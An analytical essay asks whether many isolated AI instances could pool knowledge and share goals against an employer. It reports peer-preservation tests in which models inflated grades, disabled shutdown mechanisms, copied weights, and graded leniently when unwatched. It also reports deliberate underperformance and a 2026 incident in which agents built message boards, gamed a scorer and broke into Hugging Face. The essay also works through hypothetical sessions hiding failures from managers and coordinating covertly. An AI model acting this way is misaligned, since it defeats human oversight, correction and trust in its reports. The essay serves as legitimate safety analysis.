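The objection is on firmer ground when it relies on missing facts. Suppose that getting rid of the bad bearings takes five of them: the company changed makes in March, the new make fails twice as often, the repair crews' overtime went on replacing it, the old supplier still has stock, and the contract lets the company cancel. Suppose also that each session comes across each fact with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. The probability that a session has all five is

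0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or one in 3,125. Out of a million sessions a year, about 320 have everything they need, which is a little less than one a day. If strict roles show each session only one of the five facts, no session ever has them all. If all five are in a record that every session reads, every session has them.

Between these extremes, the chance of having all five facts rises quickly as more sessions pool their notes. With *n* sessions, the chance that at least one has seen a given fact is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the chance that the pool contains all five is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)⁵.

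| Arrangement | Chance that all five facts are together |
|---|---|
| Strict roles, one fact per session | 0 |
| One session on its own | 0.03% |
| Two sessions pool their notes | 0.6% |
| Ten sessions pool their notes | 57% |
| Twenty sessions pool their notes | 94% |
| One record that every session reads | 100% |

Scattering the facts therefore protects the company from its AI workers only if the sessions pool almost nothing. The figure for a single session also depends heavily on assuming that it sees each fact independently. Facts about bearings tend to be in the same files, so a session that has seen one is more likely to see the rest. If one session in five could open the complete file and the others saw nothing, each fact would still reach only a fifth of the sessions, but 200,000 sessions a year would have all five.

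Halpern and Moses describe an extreme case in which processors share one memory and know only what it contains. Everything the group knows in the distributed sense is then known to every member and is also common knowledge, so the levels of group knowledge no longer differ. A company's shared folder falls short of this, since a session has to open a file to learn what is in it and may not be able to tell who else has done so. But it comes close enough to defeat an objection that relies on each session having only a fragment of the knowledge.

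An instance can have the facts and still not use them. The usual definition of knowledge in epistemic logic leaves out this difference, because it counts a processor as knowing everything that follows from what it has in view, whether or not it ever works it out. A real instance with five facts spread over 200 pages may never connect them. If it does, it still needs a reason to act, and the obvious reason here is the company's own interest, which would lead it to tell a manager. The 320 sessions, or the million, are upper limits on how many could act against the company, and the number that would do so could be zero in either case.

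A shared record also helps the managers. If the five facts are in one place, a manager or her assistant can read them there, which reduces the information asymmetry.

### The memory that customers ask for

Customers have good reasons to want instances that remember. During 2026, developers made it easier for instances to share knowledge while they work, in addition to offering memory features that carry notes between sessions. *Silv's AI & dev updates* (Silverman, 2026) describes an experimental feature, released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, that lets a team of agents coordinate through shared task lists and a mailbox. The programmer Simon Willison noted a related feature in OpenAI's API for GPT-5.6, which lets the model start subagents for separate pieces of work. Users of either product don't have to build anything to get a group of instances that write handover notes to each other.

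Some products give up compartmentalisation altogether. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick describes personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, that connect to a person's email and financial records and react to what comes in, even when the person isn't looking. One of his agents pointed out that he had used the wrong project number in an email to his town about a permit. He was grateful, but not entirely sure how it had spotted the error. An agent like this is useful because it sees everything, so buyers are unlikely to restrict it to one fact in five.

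Forgetting also makes agents worse at their work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how two OpenAI researchers, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether agents can work out how unfamiliar game-like environments function. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. This was memory within one task, not between sessions, but a customer who could nearly triple an agent's score by letting it remember would need a strong reason to make it forget.

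People who want to oversee agents ask for records too. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which compared seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, had every agent save its work after each iteration and keep a journal of its experiments so that researchers could analyse the process afterwards. The manufacturer's managers would want the same. But later instances can also read the journal unless somebody sets the permissions so that only people can open it.

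Finally, a later model can learn from earlier records in training. Cullen and colleagues' account of workers who hold back assumes that employers train models on human workers' records, and nothing prevents them from using AI workers' records the same way. The knowledge would then move from the files into the weights, so every instance of the new model could have some of it from the start, in whatever form training preserved, and closing the shared folder would no longer take it away. A manufacturer can try to prevent this in its contract with the firm that supplies its model, but it cannot easily check what the weights contain.

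### Whether groups of models pool what they know

Bringing instances together does not guarantee that they will pool what they know. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that groups of people tend to discuss what everybody knows and neglect what only one member knows. They study this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the shared facts favour a wrong answer and members can find the right one only by combining what each knows privately.

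*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns this into a test for language models. In one task, four agents choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All of them know seven facts, including that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places have shelter or supplies ready. Each agent also knows one fact the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill. No single fact is enough to do this, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

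Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67%. People also did poorly. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, and reached 73.3% when it had every fact.

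The groups failed mostly because agents left facts out of the conversation. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew, accuracy on the three tasks rose only to 46.7%. On 18 tasks, they then added each agent's complete information to its first message, and accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is very close to giving the agents a shared record that they all read. A lighter procedure, which required each agent to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, raised accuracy to 80% for GPT-4.1 groups.

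There is at most weak evidence that larger groups gain less from discussion, a trend that would support the objector if it carried over to a million sessions. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of six improved more than groups of five, the tasks differed between group sizes, and each size above four had only five tasks.

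Several experiments from late 2026 examine what goes wrong when knowledge is split among agents. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) give the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent can honestly report only a 50% chance that the delivery was correct, whatever it has seen. Combining these reports doesn't help, even though combining the two facts would settle the question. Chu and Shen measure such losses as the difference between the best possible predictions from the reports and from the underlying facts. Here the loss is log 2, or about 0.69 in the natural units they use, which is all the information about whether the delivery was correct.

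Chu and Shen show that reporting only probabilities doesn't always lose information. When three sensors give independent readings of the same machine, the probabilities are enough to recover the full answer, after a correction for evidence that all the agents share. Information is lost when facts matter only in combination, as *p* does with "*p* implies *q*". In 60 cases of matching products to orders, combining probabilities gave 44 right answers, while passing on the specifications gave 60. The manufacturer's reporting sessions send up a monthly conclusion about spending on parts, and that kind of message can lose everything about the bearings.

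Chu and Shen also found that an agent with the complete information may fail to use it. In one test, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model received a compressed table of 1,024 entries and the code for the entry it needed. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and all 25 when given eight times as much room for reasoning. The pair of agents also made no mistakes when the one with the table first found out which entry the other needed and sent only that entry. These are small models on artificial tasks, but the results show why the row for a shared record in the table above is only an upper limit.

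A record that grows for years also has to leave things out, and somebody has to decide what. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for making that choice. Keeping the facts that the fewest agents had was no better on average than choosing at random when Imel and colleagues varied who had the useful facts and who had the misleading ones. The tasks that Li and colleagues devised favor keeping rare facts because they give the useful facts to individual agents by design. On those tasks, a small Qwen model answered 91% correctly with a memory that contained only the privately held facts, and 6% with one that contained only the shared facts.

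Keeping only relevant facts failed in a different way. In one example, a supplier passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, and a record that omits either one can change the decision even if everything in it is true. The models also gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points when the shared facts were the misleading ones. After free discussion, the full transcript led to worse decisions than no notes, because the useful facts had never come up.

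Agents can also withhold disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) used hidden profiles in which each agent recorded a private answer as well as a published one, and chose one document at a time to show the others. As the title indicates, discussion helped less when agents hid their dissent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) catalogued failures in recorded runs. Agents ignored or failed to pass on a relevant result in 300 runs, failed to find the evidence or connect it to the right question in 715, and misread evidence they had in only 14.

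All this supports the objection as a description of how groups of models have behaved, but it is much weaker support for a prediction. In Li and colleagues' test, the problem was fixed by putting the facts where every agent could see them, and developers have since started training models to work together better. The newsletter Understanding AI reports Noam Brown's explanation that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents distracted them. Brown works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, which now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to reach objectives together. Li and colleagues' figures come from models of 2025 and earlier, so they are little evidence about agents with this training, including the hundreds that organised themselves into teams during the July 2026 attack on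 Hugging Face.

### What more agents add

Even instances that cooperate well may gain little from being numerous. The newsletter cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, of what economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. In its usual form, *N* workers finish a job *N*^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, a hundred workers are a hundred times as fast as one, and if it is 0, they are no faster. Ord puts λ for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents between 0.5 and 0.7, about what economists find for human teams. A hundred agents would then work between 10 and 25 times as fast as one and use between four and ten times as much labour in total to do the same job.

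Understanding AI describes similar results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document Anthropic published about that model's abilities and risks. The largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but Brown had no evidence that the work needed so many. He said he would not give the use of multiple agents even 10% of the credit.

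In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam concludes that adding agents mainly increases speed, and that the benefit for solving harder problems shrinks very quickly. He was arguing against forecasts that doubling the number of AI researchers would at least double their output. He concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like.

A paper that researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley released on 17 September 2026 is evidence on the other side. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and one task was completed only by a team. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress as they worked. The newsletter treats it as an open question whether this holds beyond a few examples.

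Even when a team and a single agent get the same total working time, it is hard to tell whether the team's advantage comes from cooperation or from extra attempts. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a single agent that worked for 12 hours on a machine-learning task scored 52.7 on average, hardly more than the 52.0 it had reached after six. A team of two scored 57.4 in six hours, which is also 12 agent-hours. But taking the better of two agents that worked separately gave 57.6, so at this size the advantage came mostly from having a second attempt. With larger budgets, teams seemed to do better, by 75.5 to 71.4, but there were only ten team runs, and a statistical fit to the same data put the teams slightly behind.

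Other tests give mixed results on whether teams outperform single agents. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent both succeeded on 73.9% of simulated household tasks, even when the team had two to three times as much computing power. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of programming agents beat single ones, but they cost much more and their gains were smaller on harder tasks.

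These experiments mostly measure what extra labour adds when one agent could in principle do the whole job, which is a different problem from scattered knowledge. A purchasing session that has never seen the repair log will not discover the failure rate by working for twelve hours instead of six, but it would learn the rate from a short note by one maintenance session. So the first few connections between sessions can add far more than λ implies, and later ones may add nothing.

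Diminishing returns are therefore less reassuring to the managers than they seem. Because of them, a million sessions probably wouldn't be a million times as capable as one, but a group that wanted to use the five facts against the company wouldn't need a million members. Ten sessions that pool their notes have all five facts more than half the time, and one session that reads the shared record has them on its own.

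## Whether many instances pursue the same goal

A purchasing session that has read all five facts about the bearings still needs a reason to use them against the company. The objector says it has no such reason, or at least none that it shares with the other sessions. The objection depends on this premise more than on any other, because a company can bring scattered facts together by sharing a folder, but sharing a folder doesn't give the sessions a common goal.

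An instance has a *goal* here if it adjusts its actions to bring about some result and tries another route when one is blocked. As with "knows", this implies nothing about minds.

### Three ways to serve one end

Every instance might have the same goal about the world. Suppose all the sessions at the manufacturer aim to keep the factory using the new make of bearing. It doesn't matter to any of them which session achieves this, so a purchasing session would let its own order fail if that helped a reporting session hide the failure rates from the managers.

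Instances can also have goals about themselves that happen to call for the same actions. Suppose each session aims only to have its own task marked complete. Mentioning a pattern of failures could make a maintenance session wait for an engineer to investigate, so the session closes the job without comment. A purchasing session leaves out a doubt that would delay its order, and a reporting session leaves out anything that might make a manager send the report back. Together they hide the problem as well as a conspiracy would, although none of them has a stake in whether the others succeed. Their cooperation is fragile for the same reason, since a maintenance session will blame the purchasing sessions if that lets it finish sooner.

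If the instances' goals differ, a procedure might still combine them into one, as a vote or a chairman does for a committee. For example, purchasing sessions might aim for low prices and maintenance sessions for few stoppages, but the group could still follow a single policy on bearings.

Instances with identical weights can pursue different goals about the world. When two copies of a chess program play each other, they run the same code, but each tries to win, so they pursue opposite results. Instances of a language model also share weights but have different instructions and tasks. Training a model to finish its tasks gives every instance a goal of the same form, "my task succeeds", but the result this requires in the world differs from task to task. For a million instances to share a goal about the world, training would have to produce an aim that concerns something beyond the task and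 persists under almost any instructions.

An observer could tell whether an instance aims at the group's success or only its own by watching what it does when it can help the others only by failing at its own task. An instance that aims only at its own success will carry on with the task, whereas some agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave up their own tasks for the group. In either case, a common goal does not harm the managers if they share it, because a worker's knowledge gives it power over a manager only where their goals differ.

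### Silence without a conspiracy

Instances that have the same dispositions can act together without sending each other anything. Suppose 100 instances have each come across the bearings' failure rate, and each leaves it out of its report with a probability of 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them leave it out is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027,

which is about 0.003%, or one in 38,000. The manager can expect to hear about the failures from ten of them. But if one shared disposition decides for all 100, the chance that nobody tells her is 90%. Each instance is exactly as secretive as before.

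Large human conspiracies tend to fail because every new member might talk. Adding copies of an AI that share one disposition doesn't add that risk. A security team also has nothing to intercept, because the instances don't send each other messages.

Real instances are probably somewhere between these extremes. If the 100 instances are divided among the manufacturer's four roles, and all those in a role decide alike, the chance that none of them talks is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If instead the manager thinks there is only a 10% chance that a common disposition makes all 100 decide alike, and that otherwise they decide independently, the chance of silence is about 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. That is still more than 3,000 times the chance if they certainly decided independently. She can rely on somebody talking only if she is almost certain that the instances decide independently, and their shared weights are a good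 reason to doubt that.

But if she catches one instance withholding the failure rate, she learns what the others probably do, and the developer can retrain them all at once. For this to work, her test has to resemble the real work closely enough to bring out the same disposition.

### Choosing alike

Silence is easy to coordinate because there is only one way to stay silent. Other joint actions, such as leaving notes for each other in a file, require everyone to pick the same option from several that would work equally well. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often manage this by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a *focal point*. Suppose two people who cannot communicate win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

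Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games of this kind. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some people had simply picked an answer, some had guessed what a partner would pick, and some had tried to match the partner. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The score was the chance that two randomly drawn answers would match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. For example, if six of ten players choose one of four options and the rest split evenly between two others, the chance of a match is 34/90, or 0.38, and the score is 1.5.

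The models did best against people when simply told to pick. Their advantage narrowed when they were told to guess or to match, and people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions, several of which depended on local culture. Groups of models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups because their answers varied less, as expected if copies agree because they are similar and trying to agree adds little. Extra reasoning didn't help either. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B often produced a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which the researchers had shuffled.

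In another game, two players with partly opposed interests each said who should get each disk on a board, and both lost points for any disk they disagreed about. Playing against recorded human choices, gpt-oss-120B behaved much like a strategy designed to be cooperative. This is some evidence that instances with goals about themselves might avoid fighting over small things. But the main results come from open models well behind the best systems of late 2026, and every game gave the players a reason to agree. The results show how instances might carry out a common aim with little effort, but they don't establish whether instances have a common aim.

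### Whether a model has one set of preferences

The best-known evidence that they might is in *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, which ranged from the gift of a pet parrot to a legal right for AI systems to own property. The models had to reply with "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then looked for a single ranking that would account for the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

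Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

If a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, no ranking fits its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1% of triples in the largest models. Random answers would produce them in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible results of the three comparisons are cycles. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. As models became more capable, those from different developers ranked outcomes more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to overlapping training data.

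Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower rankings to outcomes in which their own values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show current models actively resisting change. But larger models increasingly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion.

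These results count against the objection, because separate sessions with no memory of one another gave consistent answers about what the world should be like, as we would expect if they shared a goal for it. But the models were answering standalone questions, and instances in the middle of a task may behave differently.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task a model is doing changes how it ranks options. They note that the rankings in *Utility Engineering* had remained stable under translation into seven languages, rewording, different option labels and irrelevant text before the question. They kept the questions the same but had models answer them while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no particular task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models.

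In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of the 300 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers most, in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the smallest model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, changed least, in 15. So a model that is consistent within one context may still change a lot between contexts. Compared with their average, all five models leaned further towards poorer countries when writing a video script and further towards richer ones when they had no task.

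The other experiment covered 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. Models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order when the context changed, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that treats one life in one country as worth ten in another while writing a news article might treat it as worth four, or 25, while writing a school essay. The answers changed most on topics such as harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, the preferences that would matter most if instances acted against people.

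These studies did not test purchasing and accounts as contexts. If they have the same effect as news articles and school essays, dividing the manufacturer's work into roles divides dispositions as well as facts. All the purchasing sessions might then lean the same way on bearings while the reporting sessions lean another way, and 66% would be a better estimate of the chance of silence than 90%.

It is also unclear whether the rankings motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the ranking exercise with seven models and got equally tidy results, with the fitted rankings predicting 94.4% of choices not used to fit them. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular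 outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome high in half the cases and low in the other half. A panel of three other models compared the results without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

The work done for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman tested every model on every type of task, and the favoured outcome did not reliably produce better work in any of the 28 combinations. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the work won 76.8% of the time, and quality rose reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. This shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could tell good work from bad.

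Another result counts somewhat against the objection. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor mentioned. Zhou and Ackerman, who had already excluded outright refusals, say this looks like deliberate underperformance. They had picked harms that developers probably train models to avoid, so a disposition from training does seem to have outweighed the task here, and all instances of a model probably share it. Preferences may also affect advice more than effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on charitable donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they worked. In the manufacturer's case, slanted advice from the reporting sessions can do more damage than dull prose.

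### Protecting other models

A more direct test is whether a model will work for another model's benefit when nobody has asked it to. Potter and colleagues (2026) reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all eight models they tested did so. Their tests, described in Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), were set in a fictional AI company. The model under test had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions never mentioned protecting the other model. A file or a memory record described how well the two had worked together.

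The models inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism and copied weights to other servers. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of runs when the other model had a good record with Gemini. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro was allowed to move only recently updated files, and the other model's weights were too old, so it made a copy with a new date to make them qualify. This fits the definition of a goal rather well, since the model found a way round the rule that blocked it. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical.

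One criticism of earlier experiments in which models tried to save themselves is that the prompts provoked the behaviour. Kahn reports Google DeepMind research in which such behaviour almost disappeared once the prompts no longer included language stressing how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the work on protecting other models, said her team's prompts contained no such language.

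*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not always its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals. Those for Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20 points, and the original team also got different numbers when they reran it with the same set-up. Within one family of Qwen models, the smaller ones generally protected others more, so it isn't clear that the behaviour will grow as models improve.

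The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems feel loyalty to their own kind. More likely, training to avoid harm has made the models too reluctant to see anyone dismissed, though neither team has established the cause.

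Why the models were lenient matters less to the manufacturer than the fact that they were. A company that uses one AI worker to check another needs the checker to report bad work, and these models were lenient in the same direction without agreeing to be. They were more lenient when there was a record of good relations, which instances have only if somebody keeps one. Persistent memory could therefore give instances a reason to protect one another, as well as more information to use in doing so.

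### Making one goal out of several

Instances with different goals could still act as one if a procedure combined their separate views into a common view. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent in its own right if it has views about how things are, aims for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A company can meet this standard, and nothing in their account prevents a set of AI instances from meeting it too. Keeping the group's views consistent is difficult, because majority voting can produce inconsistent views even when every member's own views are consistent.

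Suppose three instances have to decide whether to go back to the old make of bearing. They agree that the company should do so only if the new make fails too often (*p*) and the old supplier can deliver at a price the company can afford (*q*).

| Instance | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Purchasing | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

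Each instance's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and denies that both are true. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. A manager who asked the group about the two claims would conclude that it favoured the old bearings, but one who asked for its decision would get the opposite answer. If each instance judged *p* and *q* by tossing a coin for each, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%.

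List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a group a complete and consistent set of views on linked claims like these if it works for any consistent views the members might have, treats the members equally and decides every claim by the same rule. To act as a single agent, a group must give up one of these three conditions.

The group could vote only on *p* and *q* and deduce the rest. The three instances would then go back to the old bearings, although two of them think that is a mistake. If the group also votes on a third claim, *r*, that the contract allows the company to cancel, and each instance doubts a different one of the three claims, every claim passes by two votes to one. The group concludes that all three are true and cancels the contract, although every instance thinks it shouldn't. So even if no instance has this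 goal, the objector must also show that the instances have no such procedure before concluding that no agent has it.

In the manufacturer's case, the million sessions do not vote. A group that decided *p* on Monday and *q* on Tuesday would need a record of both decisions to notice that they contradicted each other, and stateless instances without shared notes would have no such record. Identical copies with the same instructions would rarely disagree once they had seen the same facts, so they would need a voting procedure less than a human committee does.

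Companies that run groups of agents often avoid the dilemma by putting one agent in charge of the others. This makes the group's views as consistent as the supervisor's, but it gives up equal treatment. It also changes what the objector has to prove. If the supervisor collects the facts and gives the orders, the managers have to worry about the supervisor's goal. It hardly matters whether the instances under it share that goal, as long as they follow its orders.

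### One agent or a crowd

People who write about AI risk disagree about how far copies of a model should count as one agent. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies there might be. He assumed that training the first AI able to do roughly what a person can do at a computer would take 10³⁰ operations, and that running it would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

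Karnofsky argued that a population of this size could defeat humanity if it set out to. He assumed the copies shared that aim, and imagined them as separate agents that might coordinate by email. When a reader asked whether AI systems would share goals, he replied that there was no clear answer, but the chance seemed reasonably high if developers made them all in very similar ways.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who makes forecasts about AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a few companies each ran a million copies of its best one to three systems, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's scepticism, thought rival AI factions might never form, because the systems could all be copies of one model or products of similar training. A developer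 can also retrain millions of copies at once, which no government can do to its citizens. On this view, a million instances can more plausibly be called a single agent than a nation can.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett disagrees. He accepts that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he expects this ability to grow gradually and vary between systems. People would then notice the harm while it was still limited and could hold back. He thinks humans will hand over control of the world, if they do, when AI systems are only modestly better than people at coordinating, so humans would not face a perfectly united bloc while still in charge. Systems with different aims would also have good reasons to trade and obey laws, as people do. Other sceptics add that if one group of AI systems tried to take over, many others would side with the humans because the existing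 order suited them better. The usual reply to Barnett is that gradual progress can still end in systems that act as one.

A stronger reply is that instances can share dispositions without any skill at coordinating. The 100 silent instances needed none, so watching that skill grow slowly would give no warning of them. Shared dispositions can also change overnight. If the manufacturer's supplier replaces its model on a Tuesday, all 2,700 of Wednesday's sessions may have a new one. Barnett's argument works better for alliances between different systems that have to bargain with each other.

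Kokotajlo's count of minds has the opposite weakness. It assumes that a million copies of a system share one set of values, but in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments a single model weighed harm and self-preservation differently across kinds of task. Ten models, each used in a hundred kinds of job, might behave like ten agents, a thousand, or some number in between. That number could also vary with how strongly training shaped the models' behavior on the matter in question.

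Even a strong shared disposition is also less than control in the full sense, because it may give way as soon as somebody resists. If sessions leave out the failure rates only because they share a habit of brevity, they will include them once the manager asks. Experiments that offer a single choice between two outcomes can't distinguish such a habit from a goal. The tests by Potter and colleagues come closer to doing so, because some of the models graded honestly when they believed people were watching and leniently when they didn't, which a habit of generous marking would not explain. But the model under test was protecting one colleague in one task, and it didn't have to keep this up alongside a million others against a manager who had become suspicious.

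## The 2026 case in which isolated agents pooled what they knew

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. Over five days they shared what they had learned, divided up work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Because nobody planned this as an experiment in cooperation, it tests the objection better than most experiments do. The agents had separate tasks, separate working texts and no instructions to help each other.

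The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR published its report on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident. In both reports, an *agent* is an instance that can run programs and use other tools as well as write text.

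### Unsolvable tasks and a shared store

From 7 July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own closed-off computing environment and budget for thinking and acting. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure everything the models could do.

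However, all the agents installed software from the same internal store, and an agent looking through it could see what others had fetched. Like the manufacturer's order history and repair log, the store was a persistent memory that nobody had planned.

Many of the tasks had no solution. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the flaws can't be used to do what the task requires. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved.

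An agent with an unsolvable task could pass only by fooling the program that scored it. The same kind of scorer marked every task, so one trick might work for all of them. Agents that had each been trying to pass their own task therefore came to share the aim of finding such a trick. This shared aim owed much to a common obstacle, whereas the objector expects a common goal to come from something deep, such as training. At the manufacturer, a faulty approval form that rejected every valid order could give the purchasing sessions a common aim in the same way.

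Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get round the check they expected. The mistake spread on the board as easily as the facts did, because agents that arrived later learned of the supposed check from those already there.

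### A board that came back after OpenAI erased it

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 left a note in the store asking for ideas about its unsolvable task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part. These agents posted what they found, whereas the groups that Li and colleagues tested failed mostly because agents left facts out of the conversation. METR counted more than 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, about 19,000 that asked a question or made a request, and fewer than 4,000 that coordinated work. Sharing usually had no clear benefit for the agent that did it, and METR noticed no agents free-riding on others' work.

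The founder didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board five hours earlier in another part of the store. Agents in earlier tests had made boards too, and were already leaving each other notes in late June. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity crashed the store. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the store, which erased all the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the following afternoon, about 20 hours after the first run in METR's records began, agents were exchanging messages again.

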